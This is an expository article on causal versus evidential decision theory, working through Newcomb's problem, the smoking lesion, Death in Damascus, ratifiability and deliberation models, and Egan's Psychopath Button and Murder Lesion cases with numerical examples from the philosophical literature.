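# Newcomb-style predictor problems and other puzzles of rational choice

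## How causal and evidential decision theory score a choice

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when she does not know everything that bears on the outcome. The usual rule is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and take the option with the highest average. Newcomb-style problems are thought experiments in which this rule is ambiguous, because a choice is evidence about a fact it does not cause, such as a forecast someone made yesterday or a gene the chooser has carried since birth. The physicist William Newcomb devised the original puzzle in 1960, and philosophers have argued about it since Robert Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

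Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by the outcomes they would cause, while its rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks them by the outcomes they are evidence for. The theories agree whenever the evidence an act provides matches its effects, as it does in most ordinary decisions, and the puzzles come from cases where the two differ.

### The two formulas

An *option* is something the agent can do at will. A *state* is a possible condition of the world that her choice does not cause. An option and a state together determine an outcome, and the outcome's *utility* is a number that measures how much she wants it. In the money cases below, a dollar counts as one unit of utility. Her *credence* in a state is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1.

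Write C(k) for her credence in state k, and v(a, k) for the utility of taking option a when k is the true state. The two theories then use these sums, each running over all the states:

U(a) = Σ C(k) × v(a, k)

V(a) = Σ C(k given a) × v(a, k)

CDT recommends the option with the highest U-value, and EDT the option with the highest V-value. U and V differ only in their weights. V uses C(k given a), the agent's credence in k on the supposition that she takes a, which is her credence in k and a together divided by her credence in a. These weights can change from one option to the next, whereas U uses the same weights for every option.

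The letters U and V come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper compared the two theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that they meant V to measure how welcome the news of an act would be and U to measure how well the act serves the agent's goals. Their version of U used credences in conditionals of the form "if I did a, k would obtain". David Lewis instead built the causal information into the states, so that each state specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. The two versions agree on the cases discussed here.

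Neither weighting is obviously mistaken. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain the appeal of each in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Someone who wants to know how she would fare by taking a should look only at the worlds in which she takes a, and C(k given a) is how likely k is in those worlds. On the other hand, she cannot affect k, so it seems odd for the probability of k to change from one option to another.

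### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. She knows this setup but not his prediction.

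| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figure that MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use, and that he is equally good at spotting both kinds of chooser. Then:

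V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box by a wide margin. Let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. Taking one box has a U-value of $1,000,000 × p, and taking both has a U-value of $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking both, by a margin of $1,000 whatever the value of p.

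The theories can disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. The clear box is worth a thousandth of the million, so V is higher for leaving it whenever doing so raises the agent's credence in the million by more than 0.001, which happens at any accuracy above 50.05%. Perfect accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Some philosophers think that with an infallible predictor the choice is between a million and a thousand, but causal theorists reply that even then the one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both.

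The case for taking both boxes rests on *dominance*. One option dominates another if it is better in every state. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. The agent comes out $1,000 ahead either way, so she need not know how good the predictor is. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent already knows what this advice would be, so it is hard to see why she should do anything else.

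This reasoning is safe only when the choice has no influence on the states. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe an extortionist who will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Refusing leaves her $10 better off if the windshield ends up whole, and $10 better off if it ends up broken. She should pay all the same, since paying is what keeps it whole and a new one costs $1,000. Nothing of the kind holds for the boxes, whose contents the agent cannot change. (Spencer and Wells are two-boxers themselves, but they think that dominance has exceptions even when the agent has no influence on the states.)

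One-boxers point out that people who took one box nearly always left with a million, while those who took both nearly always left with a thousand. Everyone wanted only money, so a way of choosing that reliably yields less of it looks like a bad one. The argument got its name from David Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), which quotes the taunt he and other two-boxers faced: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

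Lewis replied that the two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because the predictor had set the riches aside for people who choose irrationally and left none in the box for them. The textbook chapter offers an analogy with two buttons, marked "blonde" and "dark". Whoever presses the button that matches her hair gets a million if she is blonde and a thousand if she is dark. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" leaves rich, yet a dark-haired person would gain nothing by pressing it. The analogy shows that a group's average winnings can mislead, but it will not persuade a committed one-boxer. The choice in Newcomb's problem gives the chooser new evidence about what is in the box, whereas pressing a button tells people nothing new about their hair, because they already know its colour. EDT therefore also recommends that a dark-haired person press "dark".

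Lewis did not think his reply refuted anyone. If an evidentialist expects a choice to come with a million dollars, that choice is rational by her standard, so she need not grant that the predictor rewards irrationality. Lewis called the result a standoff, and professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, with 39% favouring two boxes and 31% favouring one.

### The smoking lesion

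The same kind of problem can arise without a predictor. The predictor matters only because he makes the act a sign of something valuable that the act does not cause, and a common cause can do that too. In the 1950s, when it became widely known that smokers had far higher rates of cancer, tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. The *smoking lesion* is the decision problem faced by someone who believes this suggestion, which was false.

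The textbook chapter gives her these utilities: 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for smoking with cancer, and −10 for cancer without smoking. So smoking is worth one unit to her whether or not she falls ill. She is sure that it does her no harm, but it is a sign of the gene, so her credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not. Then:

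V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

EDT seems to imply that she should give up something she enjoys and believes to be harmless. Smoking has a U-value exactly 1 higher than not smoking, whatever her credence that she will get cancer, for the same reason that taking two boxes always has a U-value $1,000 higher than taking one.

Newcomb's problem has the same causal structure once it includes a reason for the predictor's success. In one causal diagram by MacDermott and colleagues, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two plays the gene's role as common cause, producing both her choice and the forecast.

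Medical cases like the smoker's allow a more confident verdict than Nozick's boxes, as *Egan and Agents* observes, and philosophers usually count them in favour of CDT. By abstaining, the smoker avoids evidence that she will get cancer, but she does not change her chance of getting it. The evidential theory's advice to abstain is the kind Lewis had in mind in *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted in 1988) when he accused the theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news".

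Two people who think alike can produce the same conflict. Suppose two prisoners each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. Confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does, so CDT recommends it. But a prisoner who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does can expect four years if she confesses (0.8 × 5) and 2.4 if she stays silent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8), so EDT recommends silence.

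### The tickle defence

Evidentialists can deny that their theory requires the smoker to abstain. The gene presumably leads to smoking by giving people an urge to smoke. An agent who feels the urge already has evidence that she carries the gene, and acting on the urge gives her no further evidence. This argument is called the *tickle defence*, where the "tickle" is whatever inner sign reveals the common cause.

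Suppose an agent who notices the urge has a credence of 0.8 that she will get cancer, and this credence no longer depends on whether she smokes. V(smoke) is still −7, but V(abstain) is 0.8 × (−10) = −8. If she notices no urge and her credence is 0.2 either way, V(smoke) is −1 and V(abstain) is −2. In both situations smoking scores 1 higher than abstaining, as it does by U.

Ellery Eells extended the defence to cases where the agent may feel no urge. He argued that a rational agent can always know her own beliefs and desires, and that a common cause can influence her choice only through them. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calls this knowledge a "metatickle". If Eells is right, an agent who knows her beliefs and desires learns nothing about the forecast from her choice of boxes, so EDT recommends taking both. This suits someone who wants EDT to match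 CDT, but an evidentialist who wants to smoke in the smoking case and take one box in Newcomb's problem has to say that the predictor detects something about her that she cannot find by introspection.

Lewis objected to the assumption of self-knowledge, arguing that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires well and that a theory of rational choice should advise them correctly too. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know what she believes and wants but be unsure how these lead to her choice, in which case the choice could still be informative.

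Brian Skyrms found a difficulty that remains even if the agent learns everything Eells supposed. In Huttegger's account of it, the agent is undecided at first, and her choice is strong evidence about the million. Taking one box therefore has the higher V-value, and she leans towards it. As she becomes surer of what she will do, her choice gives her less further evidence, and the advantage of one box shrinks. When the choice makes a difference of only 0.001 to her credence in the million, the two V-values are equal, and she stops deliberating before she is certain what she will do. She has reached a *deliberative equilibrium*, a state of inclination that further reflection gives her no reason to change, without having settled on two boxes. Huttegger drops one of the assumptions behind this model and describes forms of deliberation that do end in two-boxing. He does not claim that deliberation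 always will, because the causal and evidential theories can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices.

Howard Sobel thought that even if EDT always agreed with causal decision theory, it could still make the right recommendation for the wrong reason. A causal theorist thinks the smoker may smoke because smoking does her no harm, regardless of how much she has already learned from her urges.

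### What the later cases change

In Newcomb's problem, CDT's verdict does not depend on what the agent expects herself to do. If she is 90% sure that she will take one box, her credence that the million is in the opaque box is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, so taking one box has a U-value of $892,000 and taking both has a U-value of $893,000. If she is 90% sure that she will take both, the figures drop to $108,000 and $109,000. CDT favors taking both boxes by $1,000 in each case.

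Without dominance there is no such guarantee. In Death in Damascus, for instance, the more the agent expects to choose one option, the better the other looks. One response is to require an option to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still has the highest U-value on the supposition that she chooses it.

Other cases concern *policies*, rules for what to do in each situation the agent might meet. Causal theorists can agree that someone who expects to face Newcomb's predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose. Functional decision theory, which compares what would happen under different outputs of the agent's decision procedure, recommends taking one box even then. In some other cases, the dispute is over how many options a rational agent may choose between. In others, the predictor pays only those who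 choose irrationally, so the agent cannot work out her payoffs until she knows which choice is rational.

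## Death in Damascus, where either choice counts against itself

In *Death in Damascus*, neither option dominates, so CDT's verdict depends on what the agent expects himself to do. Gibbard and Harper (1978) took the case from an old tale that Somerset Maugham had retold in 1933. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. That night the man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death explains he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew they would meet in Aleppo.

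Gibbard and Harper turn the tale into a decision problem by supposing that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in at the appointed time. He knows all this before he chooses. He cannot change the entry, but his going to a city is strong evidence that the book names it.

Suppose first that he cares only about surviving. If he thinks the book probably lists Damascus, leaving has the higher U-value, so he gets ready to go. But now he expects to be in Aleppo, which is evidence that the book lists Aleppo. Once his credence that it lists Aleppo passes one half, staying has the higher U-value. If he then decides to stay, the book is more likely to list Damascus, and leaving looks better again. Armendt (2019) points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that this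 kind of instability can arise without any outside information, because the agent's own deliberation gives him new evidence.

In this version, the man is as likely to die in one city as in the other, so the two V-values are equal and EDT doesn't favor either choice.

### An uneven version

The theories recommend different choices when travelling is slightly worse than staying. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) values survival at 10 and death at 0, and subtracts 1 for the journey. Suppose also that Death's predictions are 90% accurate, whichever city the man chooses.

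| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Leave for Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

V(stay) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1

V(leave) = 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0

EDT therefore recommends staying. The man will probably die in either city, and by staying he at least saves the cost of the journey.

For CDT, let d be his credence that Death is waiting in Damascus. Then:

U(stay) = 10 × (1 − d)

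U(leave) = 9 × d − 1 × (1 − d) = 10 × d − 1

The two are equal when d = 0.55. CDT recommends leaving when d is higher and staying when it is lower. But d depends on what he expects to do. If s is his credence that he will stay, then d = 0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8 × s, which equals 0.55 when s = 0.5625. So CDT recommends leaving whenever he is more than 56.25% confident that he will stay, and staying whenever he is less confident.

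EDT's advice is more stable, since V does not depend on how likely he thinks he is to stay. But following it means staying even though he believes that leaving would turn out better. Once he has settled on staying, he is 90% sure that Death is in Damascus, so by his own estimate leaving would be worth 8 and staying only 1.

Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, gives a starker example. An agent may open one of two boxes, one black and one white, which a nearly perfect predictor has already filled. If the predictor foresaw that she would open the black box, it put $2 in that box and $1,000,000 in the white one. If it foresaw that she would open the white box, it put $1 in that box and $1,000 in the black one. EDT recommends the black box, because $2 is better than $1. Yet as the agent reaches for the black box, she is almost certain that the white one holds a million dollars. Schwarz thinks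 that opening the black box is as irrational as taking one box in Newcomb's problem, though he grants that this won't persuade a convinced one-boxer. He thinks that deciding on the white box would also be irrational.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who had developed the evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), came to think that it gave the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. In the book's second edition (1983), he proposed that an agent should choose a ratifiable option. To judge whether an option is ratifiable, she assesses it with the credences she would have if she had finally decided on it.

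Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes this exact. Write U(b given a) for the U-value of option b, worked out with the credences the agent would have on learning that she does a. Then:

a is ratifiable if and only if U(a given a) ≥ U(b given a) for every alternative b

The left-hand side, U(a given a), equals V(a). William Harper's definition refers to what would happen if the agent did something else, and Skyrms notes that it is equivalent to this one under reasonable assumptions.

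In Newcomb's problem the test gives Jeffrey the answer he wanted. Taking both boxes has the higher U-value whatever the agent expects herself to do, so it is the only ratifiable option. In the uneven version of Death in Damascus, neither option passes:

| | U(stay) | U(leave) |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing that he stays | 1 | 8 |
| Supposing that he leaves | 9 | 0 |

The lack of a ratifiable option also limits what agents can know about themselves. Skyrms proves that an agent who knows she will end up maximising U, and knows how she will break any tie, also knows that she will choose a ratifiable option. The man in Damascus has no such option, so he cannot know both things. In a similar case with a predictor who is never wrong, Skyrms shows that an agent who does not know how she will break ties can consistently expect to maximise U, but only if her credences already give the options equal U-values.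 He suggests that someone who sees in advance that no option is ratifiable may as well take the one with the highest current U-value and accept the regret.

Requiring ratifiability can lead to a bad choice even when some option is ratifiable. Schwarz, following an objection by Skyrms, adds a third option to the choice between two boxes. The agent may open neither box and receive one cent, and the predictor left both boxes empty if she foresaw this. Opening neither is then the only ratifiable option, even though an agent who opens a box can expect at least a dollar.

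### Tossing a coin

Harper's answer to Death in Damascus was to let the man randomise. In the version where travel is free, suppose that Death cannot foresee how a fair coin will land, and that the man thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, supposing he tosses the coin. On that supposition, staying, leaving and tossing the coin are all worth 5. No option is better than tossing the coin, so tossing it is ratifiable. Weirich (1988) summarises Harper's general rule as choosing the ratifiable option with the highest causal expected utility.

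In the uneven version, if the man's credence that Death is in Damascus is 0.5 given that he tosses a fair coin, then staying is worth 5, leaving is worth 4 and the toss is worth 4.5, so he would do better to stay without tossing. A randomising device is ratifiable here only if his credence that Death is in Damascus, given that he uses the device, is exactly 0.55. A device that keeps him in Damascus 56.25% of the time would meet this condition if Death's forecasts tracked its bias as they track his own inclinations.

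Joyce (2009) argues in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* that using a coin does not guarantee the right credence. Suppose that deciding to toss it tells the man nothing about the appointment, and that he starts with a credence of 0.7 that Death is in Damascus. Staying is then worth 3 and leaving 6. Any mixture of the two is worth something in between, so leaving outright is better than tossing the coin.

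Death might also penalise randomising. Paul Weirich imagined that Death would know if the man used a coin and would drop his other appointments to find him, wherever he was. Skyrms adds that the randomising device might cost too much to be worth using (a question that comes up again with the Frustrater), or that a predictor might foresee its result. A person can also usually ignore the result of a coin toss. If the coin sends the man to Aleppo, he can still stay at home, and Joyce notes that the statistics behind the forecast may already include people who did the same.

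Even where tossing a coin works, it may not solve the original problem. Armendt thinks that randomising may be a good idea and that banning it is an artificial restriction, but he warns against solving a decision problem by adding options to it. Weirich wanted a rule that did not require freely available coins. He proposed a second kind of expected utility for choosing among the ratifiable options, and proved that this method yields a solution in every finite decision problem.

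### Deliberating to an equilibrium

The man keeps changing his mind if he becomes certain of each choice as soon as it looks better. Skyrms modelled a more gradual process, and Arntzenius, Joyce and Armendt draw on it. The agent has credences about which option she will choose as well as about the states. She works out each option's U-value and compares it with the average U-value of her options, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to choose each. She then becomes more confident that she will choose the options that score above the average. This changes her credences in the states, so she works out the U-values again.

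Joyce gives a simple rule for the shift, which applies when the U-values are positive:

new credence in a = old credence in a × U(a) ÷ average U-value

Suppose that the man starts out 90% confident that he will stay, in the uneven version. His credence that Death is in Damascus is 0.82, so staying is worth 1.8 and leaving 7.2. The average is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 7.2 = 2.34. His new credence that he will stay is 0.9 × 1.8 ÷ 2.34, or about 0.69. Repeating the calculation gives:

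| | Credence that he will stay | Credence that Death is in Damascus | U(stay) | U(leave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.820 | 1.80 | 7.20 |
| After one revision | 0.692 | 0.654 | 3.46 | 5.54 |
| After two | 0.584 | 0.568 | 4.32 | 4.68 |
| After three | 0.565 | 0.552 | 4.48 | 4.52 |
| Equilibrium | 0.5625 | 0.55 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

If he starts out evenly divided instead, staying is worth 5 and leaving 4. His confidence that he will stay then rises towards the same equilibrium. Armendt explains that in Death in Damascus a continuous process of this kind always converges. A process that moves in separate steps can swing back and forth, but it also converges if the agent's adjustments get smaller over time.

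*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2008) argues that an equilibrium exists much more generally. If there are finitely many options and states, and a small change in the agent's credences makes only a small change in how she revises them, then Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one set of credences that her revision rule leaves unchanged. The argument does not cover a predictor who responds abruptly to the agent's credences, and some later cases have no equilibrium.

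In the table, the man's credences in the states given his choice stay fixed, so he remains 90% sure of meeting Death wherever he goes. Joyce calls this "free" updating and contrasts it with "constrained" updating, which holds fixed how likely each choice is given each state. Suppose the man begins with a credence of 0.5 in each city and each choice, and always thinks himself 90% likely to stay if the book lists Damascus and 10% likely to stay if it lists Aleppo. He is still indifferent when his credence that Death is in Damascus is 0.55. His credence that he will stay is then 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.54, compared with 0.5625 under free updating. Joyce leans towards constrained updating, at least where the state influences the choice, but says he has no principled argument against free updating.

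Schwarz likes Skyrms's picture but asks why discovering that an option has the higher U-value should make an agent very slightly more confident that she will choose it. He also points out that a problem can have several equilibria, and that gradual deliberation may not lead to the best one.

### Picking a city and regretting it

At the equilibrium the man is indifferent between the cities, but he still has to be in one of them tomorrow. Joyce thinks he may pick either. On his view, an agent should always evaluate her options by their U-values, but she should act on those values only under further conditions. One is that they reflect all the relevant evidence available to her, including evidence about what she is likely to do. Another is that they are consistent with her being confident that she will choose rationally.

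A man who is 90% sure that he will stay fails both conditions. He has not yet allowed for the fact that leaving has the higher U-value, which is a reason to expect that he will leave. He also thinks it only 10% likely that he will do what he currently ranks best. Both problems disappear at the equilibrium, because the U-values are equal there and any choice maximises U. Joyce therefore reads the figure of 0.5625 as the strength of the man's motive for staying, not as a sign that staying is the better choice.

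Whichever city he picks, he can foresee that he will regret it. Once he is sure that he is going to Aleppo, he estimates that going is worth 0 and that staying would have been worth 9. Joyce distinguishes a strong principle about such regret, which rules out any option that the agent knows she will regret choosing, from a weak one, which rules out such an option only if she has an alternative that she would not regret. If the man has no coin he can rely on, the strong principle forbids both cities and the weak principle forbids neither. Armendt agrees with Joyce that foreseen regret need not make a choice irrational, because in a case like this the agent would regret choosing either city.

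Arntzenius disagrees. He thinks that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, a maxim he names after Edith Piaf, who sang "Non, je ne regrette rien". His solution is a *mixed decision*, which means ending rational deliberation with particular credences about one's own acts. He does not mean that the agent uses a coin. People rarely have a suitable chance device, he says, and having one would change the problem. In the uneven case, the man's decision is his state of being 56.25% confident that he will stay. He has no reason to revise that state, so he does not regret it.

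On this view, decision theory is a way to evaluate the man's credences about his acts, not to determine whether staying or leaving is rational. Arntzenius admits that this is odd. He also suggests that an ideally rational person would be at equilibrium all along, so the gradual process is only a way to show that such a state exists. Under this proposal the man has no reason to regret his mixed decision, but he still ends up in one of the cities. When he notices which one, he has the same reason as before to wish he were in the other.

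Armendt sees no need for a special rule about equilibrium. CDT recommends whatever has the highest U-value on the agent's current credences, and that recommendation is correct for her at that moment, even if further thought would change it. Thinking takes time, and she may miss opportunities while she deliberates, so she may reasonably stop before she reaches equilibrium. If she can see where her deliberation is heading, Armendt's advice is to "just pick". He thinks Joyce and Arntzenius could accept this as a shortcut, since the exact equilibrium is hard to work out in all but the simplest problems.

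Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argue that the equilibrium should have more influence on what people do. In their version, survival is worth $1,000, the journey costs $1 and Death is never wrong, so the agent settles on a credence of 0.5005 that she will stay. If she faced many such choices and predictably stayed 90% of the time, that credence would be badly calibrated. They therefore assume that she decides by something like a mental coin toss, with a 0.5005 chance of staying. She cannot predict how the coin will land, but Death can, so she dies whichever city she chooses. They take this as a reason to prefer functional decision theory, which treats Death's forecast as depending on the output of the agent's decision procedure.

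Schwarz suggests that indecision may be the rational outcome. If an agent's options are states of mind, such as intending to stay, intending to leave or being undecided between them, indecision can be an option. In his two-box problem, it is the only ratifiable one. He is not fully convinced, because someone might punish indecision just as Death might punish tossing a coin.

### Khan's test of the metatickle defence

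Huttegger's model of deliberation can bring an evidentialist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Khan asks whether it can also reconcile EDT and causal decision theory in the uneven version of Death in Damascus, where EDT recommends staying and the causal theorist's deliberation ends in a mixed state. As Huttegger's agent deliberates, her inclination moves towards the option with the higher V-value. She also learns about the beliefs and desires behind her choice, so the choice gives her less and less evidence about the state of the world.

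Let x be the man's credence that Death is in Aleppo given that he stays, and let y be his credence that Death is in Aleppo given that he leaves. Then:

V(stay) = 10 × x

V(leave) = 9 × (1 − y) − y = 9 − 10 × y

Staying has the higher V-value exactly when x + y is more than 0.9. With 90% accuracy, x is 0.1 and y is 0.9, so they add up to 1. As the man deliberates, x and y move together until his choice is no longer evidence of where Death is. Khan thinks it most plausible that they meet at their average, because both reflect Death's reliability and the man has no reason to trust one more than the other. If they approach the average at the same rate, their sum stays at 1, so staying always has the higher V-value. The V-values of staying and leaving are 1 and 0 at the start, and 5 and 4 at the end. The man therefore becomes certain that he will stay.

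Newcomb's problem turns out differently because it depends on the difference between the two credences, not their sum. As the agent's choice becomes less informative, the difference shrinks towards zero and must drop below 0.001, the level needed to favour taking one box. After that she leans towards taking both boxes, wherever she started. In Damascus the man can stop treating his choice as evidence without ever reaching the point where leaving looks as good as staying.

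To reach the causal theorist's mixed state, x and y would have to meet at exactly 0.45, and the man's credence that he will stay would have to be exactly 0.5625 when they did. If they met at a higher figure he would end up certain to stay, and at a lower one certain to leave. This could happen if x and y changed at different rates and the man's inclination shifted at just the right speed, but Khan finds such a reconciliation forced. (Khan puts the target at a 0.474 chance of leaving. Her payoffs give about 0.449 if Death is 99% accurate and 0.4375 if he is 90% accurate, but her argument does not depend on the figure.)

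If the aim is to lead the evidentialist to the same mixed state as the causal theorist, the attempt therefore fails, except by coincidence. The two theories do agree about the man at the end of his deliberation, when he thinks Death equally likely to be in either city and no longer treats his choice as evidence. U and V are then the same, and both favour staying. The remaining disagreement is with a causal theorist who still takes each inclination as a sign of where Death will be. Joyce would allow such a person either to stay or to leave.

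## The Psychopath Button and the Murder Lesion

The man in Damascus has two options that look equally hopeless. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), Egan describes problems in which one option looks sensible and the other disastrous, and argues that CDT recommends the disastrous one.

In the *Psychopath Button*, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he would far rather live alongside them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Whether he is one is already settled, so pressing it would not turn him into one.

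In the *Murder Lesion*, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Killing him would be very good for her, but shooting and missing would be very bad, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts. She has practised, her gun is accurate and Alfred is a large, slow target, so she thinks she would probably hit him if she shot. But she also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment. Egan values a hit at 10, a miss at −10 and not shooting at 0. Mary's credence that she would hit if she shot is above one half, so shooting has a positive U-value. Conditional on her shooting, that credence falls below one half, so the V-value of shooting is negative.

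Egan thinks it is irrational for Mary to shoot and for Paul to press the button. He grants that some people have no clear intuition about Mary, but finds that nearly everyone agrees with him about Paul. He needs only one counterexample. *Egan and Agents* mentions informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory, which also support his view about Paul.

### The numbers

Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, gives the button these values:

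| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 beforehand, 0.9 given that he presses and 0.04 given that he refrains. (These figures imply that he starts out just over 1% confident that he will press.) Then:

U(press) = 0.05 × (−90) + 0.95 × 10 = 5

V(press) = 0.9 × (−90) + 0.1 × 10 = −80

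Refraining is worth 0 on either measure, so EDT tells Paul to refrain, while CDT, applied to his initial credences, tells him to press.

Egan traces the trouble to CDT's use of the same credences for every option, the feature that gives the right answer about the smoking lesion. The smoker's choice is evidence about her health, but smoking is worth one extra unit to her whether or not she has the gene. Paul's choice is evidence about what pressing will do, since pressing the button would benefit him if he is not a psychopath but kill him if he is. He cares about causing good results, and pressing would give him strong reason to expect that he was causing a terrible one.

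Egan adds some cases with oracles and time machines. Someone who hears from a reliable oracle that a rabid dog will bite her should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes. She should not poison the neighbours' dogs, however confident she is that she could do it. Egan thinks CDT can recommend the poisoning because it doesn't take into account her knowledge that any plan to prevent the bite will fail.

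Neither of Paul's options is ratifiable:

| | U(press) | U(refrain) |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing that he presses | −80 | 0 |
| Supposing that he refrains | 6 | 0 |

This is the same instability as in Death in Damascus, but much more lopsided. In the uneven version of that case, the man would prefer the other city by 7 if he had settled on staying and by 9 if he had settled on leaving. Paul would prefer the other option by 80 if he had settled on pressing, and by only 6 if he had settled on refraining. Let p be his credence that he will press. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.04 + 0.86 × p, and:

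U(press) = 10 − 100 × (0.04 + 0.86 × p) = 6 − 86 × p

This is zero when p is about 0.07. So the deliberative equilibrium is an inclination of about 7% to press, at which Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1. In a symmetrical dilemma the equilibrium is an even split, and few people mind if a theory favors neither option. Here most people are sure that one option is right, so a causal theorist has to either justify their certainty or explain why they feel it even though it is unjustified.

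### Whether Paul has used all his evidence

Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, denies that CDT tells anyone to act on the initial U-values, because they do not yet reflect all the freely available evidence. He compares Paul to a blackjack player who has seen one of her two cards and can look at the other for free. She can work out the value of taking another card before she looks, but it would be foolish to bet on that calculation.

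Joyce works through a version of the Murder Lesion in which a hit is worth 10 and a miss −30. A fifth of the population has the lesion. Of these people, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Only 10% of the others can bring themselves to shoot, and they always hit. With a credence of 0.2 that she has the lesion, the agent gives shooting a U-value of 2. Because she believes she is free to do what she thinks best, finding that shooting scores higher should make her more confident that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion. She has taken all her evidence into account only when her credence in the lesion reaches 0.25, at which point shooting and refraining are both worth 0.

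This reasoning depends on the U-values being evidence about the lesion. Joyce imagines a chance device in her brain that produces the lesion at the moment of choice 20% of the time, whatever she prefers. Learning that she favours shooting would then give her no evidence about her aim. CDT would recommend shooting, and Joyce thinks that would be correct, since her situation would be like having a gun that misfires one time in five.

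In *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz also finds Paul's starting point odd. If pressing were rational and Paul knew that he was rational, he would know that he was going to press, and could hardly remain 95% sure that he was not a psychopath. On Armendt's more permissive view of initial credences, a Paul who had no time to think would be right to press. Joyce's reply is therefore most useful for agents who can deliberate.

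It also answers only part of Egan's objection. Joyce shows that CDT does not require an agent to shoot, but concludes that she may: "You can't go wrong in Murder Lesion, whatever you do!" He accepts this even if 99.9% of people with the lesion shoot and 99.9% of people without it refrain. Shooters would then almost always miss, and almost everyone who refrained would have had an excellent chance of killing Alfred.

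Joyce replies to people who find this incredible that psychologists have documented many firm and widely shared intuitions about choice that are mistaken. He suggests that people may be favouring the status quo, and redescribes the case so that Alfred will murder ten innocent people unless someone shoots him. Every outcome is now 10 units worse, which should not affect the choice, but some people become less comfortable with not shooting. This is a fair reason to distrust intuitions about the Murder Lesion, where opinions differed anyway. It is less clear that a similar redescription would change many minds about the button.

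### Whether two-boxers have to press

Ahmed's *Smokers and psychos* (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem does not already refute CDT, Egan's cases do not refute it either. This argument has some force, because a two-boxer already disregards what her choice reveals about a state she cannot change, and Paul cannot change whether he is a psychopath. But taking both boxes is better in every state, so the two-boxer never has to decide which credences to use. Pressing is better in only one state, and whether it has the higher U-value depends on how likely Paul thinks that state is. Someone can therefore accept the argument for two-boxing without accepting that Paul should act on his initial credence of 0.05.

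Ahmed has a more direct argument, which Schwarz sets out with three choices. In the first, Paul's original choice, he can press the original button, A, or do nothing. In the second, he can do nothing or press button B, which also kills all psychopaths but costs a small fee, and pressing B is no sign of being a psychopath. Everyone can agree that he should press B. In the third, he must press either A or B, and pressing A is again a sign of being a psychopath. This is a Newcomb problem, because A is better than B by the amount of the fee whether or not he is a psychopath. A causal theorist therefore prefers A to B and B to nothing, so it seems she must prefer A to nothing. In *Push the Button* (2012), Ahmed concludes that the intuition against pressing leads to an untenable violation of transitivity, the principle that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should prefer X to Z.

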